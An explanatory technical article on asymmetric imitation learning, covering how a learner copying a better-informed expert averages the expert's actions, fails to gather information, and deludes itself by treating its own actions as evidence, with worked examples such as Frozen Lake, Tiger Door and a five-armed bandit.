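# Asymmetric imitation learning: copying a demonstrator who knows more than the learner

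## What is asymmetric imitation learning?

Asymmetric imitation learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to copy an expert who knows something that the learner will not know when it acts. Suppose a guide crosses a frozen lake every day and can see where the ice is thin. The guide walks straight over, stepping around the weak patches. An apprentice who copies the guide but cannot see the patches also walks straight over and eventually falls in. The sensible route for the apprentice is the long one around the shore, which the guide never had a reason to demonstrate. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) use a similar lake in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* and trace the failure to the supervision. The expert does not know what the learner cannot see, and so cannot recommend actions that would be safe for the learner.

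Engineers often set up this arrangement on purpose because training this way takes less computation. In the usual recipe, described in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), they first train an expert that reads the full state of a simulator or carries expensive sensors that the finished machine will lack. They then train a second policy to imitate the expert using only the inputs available in deployment. The asymmetry also arises unplanned. For example, a human driver may have a richer picture of the scene than the car's perception system, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues note in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022).

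The expert may be a person, a logged decision-maker or a trained policy. Papers also call the expert a teacher or demonstrator, and the learner a student, trainee or imitator. Privileged information is whatever the expert uses that the learner will lack.

### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The policy's expected return is $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t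 \gamma^t r_t]$.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, whose probability $p(o_t\mid s_t)$ depends on the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to bear on such problems. The agent now has to act on its history, $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$. Its belief is the probability distribution over states given that history, $b_t(s)=P(s_t=s\mid h_t)$, and Bayes' rule updates it at each step:

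$$b_{t+1}(s')\;\propto\;p(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front reweights that prediction by how likely the new observation is in each state. In Warrington and colleagues' version of the lake, the weak ice is in one of nine interior squares, chosen at random. A learner that cannot see it starts with a belief of 1/9 on each square, and after one safe step onto an interior square it should put 1/8 on each of the other eight. Exact beliefs are hard to compute, so many designers, including Warrington and colleagues, instead give the policy a window of recent observations and actions.

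An MDP and a POMDP can share the same dynamics and rewards but have different best policies, such as going straight over the ice in the MDP and around the shore in the POMDP. The best feasible policy is the one with the highest expected return among policies that use only the history. The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. Part of that gap may be unavoidable because even the best feasible policy has to take the long way round, so a gap alone does not prove that the imitation went wrong.

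### Behavioural cloning and DAgger

Behavioural cloning is the oldest method of imitation learning. Someone records the expert at work, pairs each situation with the action the expert took, and fits an ordinary classifier or regressor to predict the action from the situation. The method doesn't require a reward, a simulator or further access to the expert. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues describe an early success, ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University whose neural network had 30 by 32 input units, five hidden units and 30 outputs.

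Imitation learning from recorded demonstrations has a known weakness even when the learner sees everything the expert sees. The learner trains on situations the expert reached, but then acts in situations it reached itself. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never reached, where the learner has no training data and may err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this compounding error. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's situations, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over $T$ steps its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and one mistake in a thousand, the bound allows 10 extra units of cost out of a possible 100. The bound is tight, since on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the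 number of steps.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the standard algorithm for interactive imitation. As in cloning, the expert acts first and a policy is trained on the record. That policy then controls some or all of the steps, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new policy is trained on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an excess cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $u$ is the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy available to the learner, averaged over all the situations collected. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, $u$ stays small and the excess cost grows in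 proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

Swamy and colleagues observe that much of the work in this field tacitly assumes the expert and learner have the same information about the state. Under that assumption, a flexible enough model can reproduce the expert exactly, and $\epsilon_N$ can shrink towards zero. When the expert has more information, $\epsilon_N$ can have a floor above zero that neither more demonstrations nor a larger network will lower. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the learner stays near a policy that is itself sometimes wrong.

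### The asymmetric objective

Write $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ for the expert, who acts on the state, and $\pi_L(a\mid h)$ for the learner, who acts on the history. Asymmetric imitation learning looks for

$$\min_{\pi_L}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,h)\sim d}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_L(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The formula does not include reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two action distributions agree, and it grows without limit as the learner's probability of an action the expert takes goes to zero. The situations in which they are compared are drawn from the distribution $d$. In behavioural cloning, $d$ comes from episodes in which the expert acted, while in DAgger it comes increasingly from episodes in which the learner acted.

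This does not require the expert's full action probabilities. If the data hold only the single action the expert took each time, maximising the learner's average log-probability of those actions minimises the same quantity in expectation, because the two objectives differ only by a term that does not depend on the learner. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve "imitation" for learning from chosen actions and "distillation" for matching a network's whole output distribution. The distinction is useful for describing data, but papers on privileged experts often ignore it, and it makes little difference to the problem of missing information.

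More importantly, the minimum is usually above zero. Suppose two positions of the weak ice produce the same history, and the expert goes left in one case and right in the other. The learner must use the same distribution over actions in both cases, so it cannot match the expert in both. The minimising policy averages the expert's choices over the states it cannot tell apart, which on the frozen lake means going straight across.

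### What is hidden, and who the expert is

How much harm the asymmetry does depends largely on what the learner is missing. In principle, the mildest case is a missing context, a hidden fact that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as the map of a building or the weight of a load. A learner with a memory may work out the context from the feedback it accumulates and then act as the expert would. Whether it does so depends on how it interprets its own past actions, because it can fall into self-delusion and mistake an action it chose at random for a hint from someone who knew the context.

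A hidden state that changes during the episode is harder to track. Warrington and colleagues simulate a child who may run out from behind a parked truck. The expert knows whether the child is there, but the learner's camera shows only the truck until it is almost too late. Swamy and colleagues point out that a longer history does not help the learner refine its estimate if the hidden fact keeps changing and leaves a trace for only one step. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, which raises the question of how much a learner loses when it can infer the hidden state most of the time but not always.

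Sometimes the learner doesn't know the expert's goal. For example, a taxi driver turns left because the passenger asked to go to the station. The goal changes what counts as success but not where the streets lead, so a learner that sees no reward and hears no request can't discover the goal by driving around. Much written text is similar, because writers have purposes and private knowledge that readers can only guess at, and a language model trained on that text faces the same problem.

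Some hidden influences on a demonstration are noise that the expert doesn't know about either. For example, a gust of wind may affect both a pilot's recorded control input and the aircraft's later position without the pilot knowing of it or responding to it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden variables that the expert observes from those that the expert does not. Both are confounders, unrecorded influences on the action and on what follows it, but only the variables the expert observes are privileged information. The learner should not reproduce the effect of the gust.

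The available fixes depend on what kind of expert the learner copies. Engineers can query a simulator-trained policy in any situation the learner reaches, using only some computing, and they can also retrain it to behave in a way the learner can follow. Human experts are harder to query. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) note in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into. A log, such as a hospital's treatment records or an archive of text, cannot be queried at all, so any conclusions drawn from it depend on assumptions about which variables influence which. Causal graphs are a way to write those assumptions down. A language model's training text is a log, but a copy of the model that has read the answer to a problem can also serve as an expert, and it can be queried without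 limit.

### Where the idea and the name came from

The central difficulty is older than the imitation literature. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced a shortcut for POMDPs called QMDP. The planner first computes the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state as if the state were visible. It then picks the action with the highest average value under its belief, $\arg\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$. These values assume that all uncertainty ends after the current step. QMDP therefore assigns no value to gathering information, and it won't choose a detour whose only benefit is to press a button that lights up a hazard.

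The phrase "privileged information" comes from supervised classification. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed a setting that Vapnik had earlier called learning using hidden information, in which training examples include extra facts that will be missing at test time. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, gives the example of predicting, from a patient's present symptoms, the outcome of a treatment after a year, using training records that also show how the symptoms developed over the first three months. The extra facts help the learner find the right prediction from present symptoms but don't change what that prediction is. In imitation, however, the privileged information affects the label that the learner copies, and the learner then faces the consequences of the action.

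Robot planning joined the two lines of work. *Learning to Gather Information via Imitation* (2016) already has the learner imitate a "clairvoyant oracle", a planner that knows the whole map during training and computes near-optimal actions. In *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017) extended the approach, tested it on a real drone, and reported up to 39% more reward than the best information-gathering heuristics of the time. They also described the learner at test time as competing with a "hallucinating oracle", which keeps a distribution over possible maps and picks the best action under it at each step. According to Swamy and colleagues, the interactive version of this training converges to the QMDP shortcut of 1995, so it also gives no value to actions that only gather information. Still, the drone results are good evidence that this flaw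 does little harm in many useful tasks.

The name "asymmetric imitation learning" goes back at least to Warrington and colleagues in 2021, who defined the objective given above and analysed its solution. The word "asymmetric" was already familiar in reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), where Pinto and colleagues had used it in 2017 for a method whose value estimator, but not its policy, sees the full state. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) lists four families of asymmetric methods: imitation, asymmetric critics, world models and representation learning. Cloning and DAgger from privileged experts are still standard baselines, and *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) includes both among its ten.

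### Two neighbouring problems

Asymmetry is a different problem from compounding error, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the learner had unlimited labels for every situation it will ever reach, and a model large enough to fit them all. Compounding error would disappear, because no situation would be unfamiliar. The apprentice on the lake would be no better off, because the labels would still be "straight across". The two problems do interact, however. A learner that lacks context makes poor choices early in an episode, those choices take it away from the situations the expert visits, and its errors then compound in the usual way.

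The other related problem is causal confusion, in which the learner observes everything relevant but relies on the wrong part of it. De Haan and colleagues describe two driving policies cloned from the same demonstrations. One receives an image of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the data well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on and fails on the road, while the second drives properly. They reproduced the effect in standard control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the inputs. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored worse when it played.

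They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions had better validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the policy without history, 0.83 against 0.99, but covered only 145 units of distance against 269. It also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though with spreads of 5.7 and 2.6 that difference is weak evidence on its own.

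The two problems need different remedies. Masking an input fixed the braking policy, but masking more of the lake would not help the apprentice, who needs either more information or a different lesson. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) nevertheless treat the two problems together, modelling the road hazard as a hidden variable that makes the driver brake and so switches on the light. The mathematics permits this, though both works add that the practical problems remain distinct. In de Haan and colleagues' example, the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, so a policy with those inputs could have driven as the expert did. If the pedestrian were behind a parked truck and only the expert knew of the danger, no choice among the learner's inputs would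 recover the expert's behaviour.

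## What does a learner copy when the expert sees more?

Given enough data and a flexible enough model, a learner that lacks part of the expert's information reproduces the expert's action probabilities averaged over the hidden states that fit what the learner has observed. Warrington and colleagues call this average the implicit policy and prove that it minimises the asymmetric objective. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a closely related result at about the same time and called it policy averaging.

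### Deriving the implicit policy

Take a single history $h$, and let $d(s\mid h)$ be the share of the training examples with that history in which the hidden state was $s$. The learner has to use one action distribution for all of these examples. Its loss on them is

$$L(h)=\sum_s d(s\mid h)\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_L(a\mid h)}.$$

The logarithm of the fraction splits into two terms. The term with $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ does not involve the learner, so it has no effect on which policy is best. In the other term, $\log\pi_L(a\mid h)$ is the same for every hidden state, so the sum over states can go first. What remains for the learner to minimise is

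$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid h)\,\log \pi_L(a\mid h),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_s d(s\mid h)\,\pi_E(a\mid s).$$

The expression equals the entropy (randomness) of the implicit policy $\bar\pi$, which the learner cannot change, plus the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_L)$. That divergence is zero only when $\pi_L=\bar\pi$, so a learner that minimises the expression copies the average. The proof assumes that the model can represent the average, and it covers only histories that occur in the training data.

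Suppose that, given a particular history, there is an 80% chance that the expert would go left and a 20% chance that it would go right. The learner then goes left 80% of the time and agrees with the expert in only 68% of cases ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). If it always went left, it would agree in 80%. Making the learner always take its most probable action avoids this loss, but doesn't solve the more serious problems below.

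The derivation assumes a fixed training distribution, but in interactive imitation the distribution changes with the learner. Warrington and colleagues show that the process still converges if each update is exact. After one round the learner has the right policy for the first step, so the second round draws its second-step situations from the right distribution, and so on. After $k$ rounds the first $k$ steps are correct, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^k$ because later steps are discounted.

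The weights $d(s\mid h)$ equal the learner's belief if the learner chose the actions in the history. If the expert chose them, the actions give information about the hidden state, so the weights differ from that belief. This causes problems once the learner acts alone.

### The loss that remains

Averaged over histories, the whole objective separates into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(h)\big]=I(A;S\mid H)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_L(\cdot\mid h))\big].$$

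The first part is the conditional mutual information between the expert's action $A$ and the hidden state $S$, given the history $H$. It measures how much knowing the hidden state as well as the history would improve a prediction of the expert's action. More data and a larger model can shrink the second part to zero, but they don't affect the first. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, state the same result for a language model that learns from a copy of itself with access to a worked solution. They add that the averaged policy is at least as random as the expert's policies are on average, so copying an expert that is always confident can make a learner less certain about which action to take.

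If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the remaining loss is the entropy of the implicit policy. If left and right are equally likely, that is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With an 80/20 split it is about 0.50. In Warrington and colleagues' experiments, the divergence under ordinary imitation levelled off at a high value. An engineer who saw this could easily blame the network or the size of the dataset, but only giving the learner more information or changing the expert would lower the divergence.

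The remaining loss is also a poor guide to how much reward the learner gives up, because the expert's choices show which action is better in each state but not by how much. Suppose left is better by one point in 80% of cases, and right is better by 100 points in the other 20%. The learner should always go right. The implicit policy goes left 80% of the time, and a learner that takes that policy's most probable action goes left every time.

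Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with another f-divergence doesn't solve this, as Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. Their counterexample has one step, two states, two observations and two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Even with infinite data, the copied policy falls short of the best feasible one by at least $(1-\epsilon)(1-\gamma_o)/4$, where $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and $\gamma_o$ measures how well the observations separate the states, with 1 meaning that they reveal the state completely. At $\gamma_o=0.5$, the guaranteed shortfall is close to an eighth of the maximum reward.

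### Squared error averages the actions themselves

Many robots and vehicles need a number as an action, such as a steering angle. Engineers often train a policy to output that number directly by minimising squared error. If the learner outputs $f(h)$, its expected error on a history is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-f(h))^2\mid h\big]=\mathrm{Var}(a\mid h)+\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid h]-f(h)\big)^2.$$

The best output is therefore the mean of the expert's actions, and the loss that remains is their variance.

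Suppose a fallen branch blocks a car's lane just before a bend. The expert can see past the bend and knows which side is clear, so it steers left ($-1$) in half the demonstrations and right ($+1$) in the other half. The learner cannot see past the bend. If it outputs the mean of the expert's actions, which is 0, it drives straight into the branch, which the expert never did. If it outputs a probability for each steering angle and samples from them, it swerves left or right at random, missing the branch but taking the blocked side half the time. Braking is probably the sensible action, but neither learner brakes.

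The two kinds of averaging are closely related, because minimising squared error is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler objective when the policy has to be a bell curve of fixed width, which cannot have one peak on the left and another on the right. A more flexible output distribution solves the problem if both sides of the branch are clear and the expert merely varies its choice, but not if the expert is responding to something hidden from the learner. The mean is often a reasonable compromise when the expert's actions differ only in degree, such as slowing to 40 or to 50 kilometres per hour.

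### Frozen Lake and Tiger Door

Warrington and colleagues measured how much averaging lowers the learner's score in two small grid worlds. In both, each move loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20, and hitting the hazard loses 100. Frozen Lake is the lake crossing with one patch of weak ice at a random interior square. In Tiger Door, which goes back to Littman and colleagues, the goal is in one of two positions and the hazard is in the other. The learner can take a detour to press a button that reveals which is which. The expert sees everything from the start in both worlds.

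The imitator learned the average of the expert's actions almost immediately. It walked straight over the lake, and in Tiger Door it went directly to one of the two positions without pressing the button. The first three columns below give the returns that Warrington and colleagues report. The last two are calculated from those returns: the expert's return minus the best feasible policy's, and the best feasible policy's return minus the imitator's.

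| World | Expert | Best feasible policy | Imitator | Gap due to missing information | Gap due to copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 | 6.66 | 30.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 | 4 | 56 |

Copying an expert who has information the learner lacks accounts for about 82% of the imitation gap in Frozen Lake and 93% in Tiger Door. The missing information itself accounts for the rest.

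The returns reported for Frozen Lake fit a five-by-five grid with the start and goal at the midpoints of opposite shores. A straight crossing then takes four moves and earns 12. The weak ice lies on the direct line one time in three, and the expert then takes two extra moves to avoid it and earns 8, for an average of 10.67. The shore route takes eight moves and earns 4. A learner that always walks straight earns 12 two times in three. Otherwise it falls in after one, two or three moves and earns −104 on average, which brings its overall average to −26.67.

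In Tiger Door, reaching the goal in seven moves gives a return of 6, and reaching the hazard in seven moves gives −114. Choosing between them at random averages −54, while going to the button first adds two moves and reduces the return to 2. In a variant with the goal one move away, Warrington and colleagues report 18 for the expert and −42 for the implicit policy, which is again the average of a correct and an incorrect guess.

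The Tiger Door figures also show that the imitation loss tracks reward only weakly. If the hazard's penalty were 1,000 points instead of 100, the expert would take the same path and the learner's loss would not change, but the learner's average return would fall from −54 to −504.

### Why the learner never looks

The implicit policy is a weighted average, so it gives an action zero probability if the expert would not take it in any of the states the learner considers possible. An expert who knows where the hazard is has no reason to press the button, so the learner never presses it either. More demonstrations only reinforce this pattern, because the expert doesn't press the button in those either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) traces the gap to the lack of exploration in the demonstrations, and its method adds a separate assumption about the penalty for exploring.

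The same reasoning applies to any safe option that only an uninformed agent would want. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. The first door needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the rest each give a penalty of 2. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. The learner opens one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors in total, its average return is −2/3, and this approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. The best feasible policy is to learn the code and take the reward of 1, but the expert never demonstrates this.

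Tasks often require gathering information. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the classic example of machine maintenance, where someone must decide when to stop a machine for inspection, even though stopping it costs money and the inspection may find nothing wrong. A simulated expert that could read the wear on every part would never order an inspection, so a policy trained to copy it wouldn't either.

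Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, give a formula for the loss from never looking. They define an informative action as one that yields an observation but that the all-seeing expert would not take in any state. The value of the information is the expected gain from choosing after the observation instead of before it, and is never negative. If this value exceeds the penalty for looking, a method that never looks loses at least the difference. In Tiger Door, the information is worth 60 points because it raises the expected return from −54 to 6. The button carries a penalty of 4 points, which leaves the 56-point difference in the table.

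Frozen Lake has no button, so the 30.6 points there have another cause. The learner ignores the stakes and risks a loss of 100 to save a few moves.

### Averaging values: the QMDP shortcut

Arora and colleagues criticize a wider group of methods that plan as if the state were visible, including the QMDP approximation. QMDP averages the values of actions, while the implicit policy averages their probabilities. A learner that trains on the expert's estimate of each action's value, as in the clairvoyant-oracle work of Choudhury and colleagues, comes close to QMDP. One that trains on the actions the expert chose comes close to the implicit policy. Because values include how much better one action is than another, QMDP correctly goes right in the earlier example with differences of one point and 100 points.

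QMDP still undervalues gathering information, which Arora and colleagues illustrate with the tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and opening the other door earns 100 points. Listening reveals where the tiger is but subtracts 1 point. Opening a door immediately earns 50 points on average, while listening first earns 99. Arora and colleagues conclude that none of these methods would lead the learner to listen.

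That is right for a learner that copies the expert's actions, since the expert never listens, but it doesn't follow from the QMDP formula. The formula assumes that the agent will know the right door at the next step whatever it does now, so listening has a value of $-1+100=99$ in either state. QMDP would therefore listen in this example, but for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent can also wait, which has a reward of $-0.5$ and reveals nothing. QMDP values waiting at 99.5, so it chooses waiting over listening. Because waiting leaves the belief unchanged, QMDP makes the same choice at every step and never opens a door.

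The two kinds of averaging can therefore fail in opposite ways, with the action-copying learner walking into the hazard and the QMDP planner putting off the decision because it expects to learn the answer without doing anything to find out. Arora and colleagues' broader warning still applies to both, since neither has any reason to give up reward to gain information. In one of their examples, a drone must find a car in a nine-square grid. It receives a reward of 100 for visiting the car, a penalty of 1 for a sideways move, and a penalty of 2 for climbing to see the whole grid. An expert that already knows where the car is flies straight to it, so it never demonstrates the climb.

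### When averaging does no harm

Averaging does no harm if the hidden state doesn't change what the expert does. If the weak ice were always on one side or the other of the direct line across the lake, the expert would always walk straight, and the learner could safely do the same without knowing where the weak ice was. In such cases the remaining loss is zero and imitation gives a best feasible policy.

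It can also be harmless when the loss is well above zero. Suppose the expert takes the left path on some days and the right path on others, for a reason the learner cannot see, and both paths are safe and equally long. The learner will never predict the choice better than chance, but it will arrive just as quickly as long as it doesn't switch back and forth between paths.

In other problems, wrong guesses do less harm because the learner can recover from them and gains information from them. Choudhury and colleagues observe that their learner makes mistakes early in an episode and imitates the oracle better as its history grows. For example, a drone that turns the wrong way still adds to its map. Arora and colleagues likewise accept that planning as if the state were visible works well when the actions that earn reward also provide the information the learner needs.

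Weihs and colleagues describe a case where mistakes only slow the learner down. In their one-dimensional Lighthouse environment, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor that extends $N$ squares in each direction, with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The learner always reaches the goal eventually, but it sees only $i$ squares around it, and its imitation policy moves left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view.

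How many extra steps this takes depends on the length of the corridor. A random walk takes $(N-i)^2$ steps on average to bring an end into view, while a learner that keeps going in one direction takes $N-i$. With $N=10$ and $i=1$, the expert needs 10 steps in total, the best feasible policy averages 19, and the imitator averages 91. If the ends are 100 squares away, the imitator wanders for an average of 9,801 steps before it sees one, compared with 99 for a learner that keeps going in one direction.

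## Why does the learner mistake its own actions for the expert's?

A learner with memory can use past actions to choose its next one. In the demonstrations, the expert chose those actions, so they were clues to what the expert knew. A learner trained by behavioural cloning keeps treating past actions as clues even when it chose them itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

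### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Suppose someone fits a model to recordings of many episodes, and the recordings leave out what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert correctly. The expert opens each box half the time, and once the expert has opened box 1, the prize must be in it. But when the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random and then conditions on the pick as if the expert had made it. It therefore assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the real probability is still one half.

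If the learner then finds the frog, conditioning gives no answer. No recorded episode contains a frog, so the formula divides zero by zero. A neural network would still produce some output, but the data doesn't determine which one.

### Conditioning and intervening

Write $\theta$ for the hidden state, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the learner observes afterwards. There are two ways to update the belief about $\theta$:

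$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The formula on the left conditions on the action. The one on the right treats the action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, meaning that something outside the usual process set it. They differ only by the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would take that action in that hidden state. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acts, but not when a learner acts without knowing $\theta$, because the learner's choice cannot provide information about $\theta$. Before the learner looks in its chosen box, conditioning on the choice gives a probability of 1 that the prize is there, while treating the choice as an intervention leaves the probability at 1/2. Over a longer episode, conditioning multiplies in one such factor for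 every past action.

The belief update for POMDPs given earlier already treats actions as interventions, because it never multiplies by the probability of the action. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineers get the correct update because they treat an action as a setting of the model rather than a random event inside it. They also mention a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command. One hypothesis is that this copy is why people cannot tickle themselves.

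Whether the learner should drop the factor depends on whether the choice determines where the prize is. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent had just chosen, the agent would be right to be certain of its location. The recorded choices and outcomes would look the same as if an expert had known where the prize was and chosen that box, so the learner needs to know the causal order as well as the data.

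Conditioning a model on a goal can introduce the same error. Some methods train a model on episodes labelled with their final score, then use it to generate actions that go with a high score. If some episodes went well because the hidden state was favourable, conditioning on a high score makes the model act as if the current hidden state were favourable too.

Dropping the factor corrects the learner's belief, but the learner still averages the expert's actions over that belief. This is the same as drawing a hidden state at random from the belief and doing what the expert would do in that state, which is known as Thompson sampling. Under broad conditions, Thompson sampling converges to the expert's policy. In Tiger Door, though, the learner would still never press the button, because the expert never does.

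### A failed pull that raises confidence

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. Ortega and colleagues use five arms, one of which is best. The expert plays the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The learner sees the pulls and payouts but not which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a 0.20 probability of being the best.

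The following example is calculated from these settings and does not appear in the paper. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. A deluded learner treats its own choice of arm as evidence, which gives arm 3 a weight of $0.2\times0.6\times0.25=0.03$ and each other arm $0.2\times0.1\times0.75=0.015$. Its belief in arm 3 rises from 0.2 to $0.03/0.09$, or 0.33. The correct update leaves out the action probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1, and belief falls to $0.05/0.65$, or 0.08. The deluded learner therefore becomes more confident in arm 3 after the failed pull, and further failures on that arm increase its confidence again.

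| Failures in a row on arm 3 | Belief when conditioning | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Each failure doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm, since $(0.6/0.1)\times(0.25/0.75)=2$. A payout multiplies them by 18, so belief in the arm rises after either outcome. The correct update divides the odds by three after a failure and multiplies them by three after a payout.

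The figure of 0.33 fits the recorded data correctly. In recorded episodes where the expert's first pull gave no reward, that arm is the best one a third of the time. The error comes from applying this fact about the expert's pulls to the learner's own.

Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the learner conditioned on its actions, it settled on arm 3 in one run and pulled it 19 times for five payouts. It mostly pulled arm 2 in another run and happened to settle on arm 1 in the third. When the learner treated its actions as interventions, it tried several arms in each run and then played arm 1 in eight or nine of the last ten pulls.

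The results go in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but the deluded runs are more repetitive than the stated settings make likely. A learner that samples from the averaged policy never gives any arm a probability above 0.6, so 18 identical pulls in a row, as in the first run, should happen about once in 10,000 attempts. The published runs probably used a greedier rule or different settings. Swamy and colleagues ran a similar bandit for much longer, and in one setting the cloned learner was still repeating its random first choice after 2,000 steps.

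### What makes the delusion stronger or weaker

A more reliable expert makes this error worse, because each of its actions carries more information about the hidden state. If the expert played the best arm 96% of the time and each other arm 1% of the time, one failure would multiply the learner's odds that the arm it tried is best by 32 instead of 2. If the expert played the best arm only 40% of the time and each other arm 15%, the factor would be 0.89, and a failure would correctly count against the arm. The factor drops below 1 when the expert plays the best arm less than about 43% of the time. In simulations, Swamy and colleagues also found that cloning coped with a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes. But a less reliable expert is not much of a remedy, because the learner copies the mistakes too.

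Better feedback weakens the delusion. With the original expert, if the best arm paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would cut the odds to about a third. The delusion vanishes when the observations reveal the hidden state before the learner acts, because the action then adds no information about that state. It also vanishes when the expert would act the same way in every hidden state. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be close enough to one of these cases for the effect to be negligible.

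More recordings of the expert do not remove the delusion. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 in an episode where the expert pulled arm 1. The recording cannot show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with arm 3 is no substitute, since the expert probably pulled arm 3 there because it was the best. Ortega and colleagues note that this holds even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and outcomes. Having the expert label the learner's own episodes does remove the delusion.

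### Cars that repeat themselves or never start

The usual symptom in practice is latching, in which the learner repeats a past action regardless of the feedback. Engineers have reported it in steering, braking and acceleration.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action predicts all but one of these steps correctly, so it scores very well on recorded data, including held-out test data. On the road, it would keep repeating its own braking and never move off. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect such copying when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can infer the previous action from its inputs, such as two successive camera frames.

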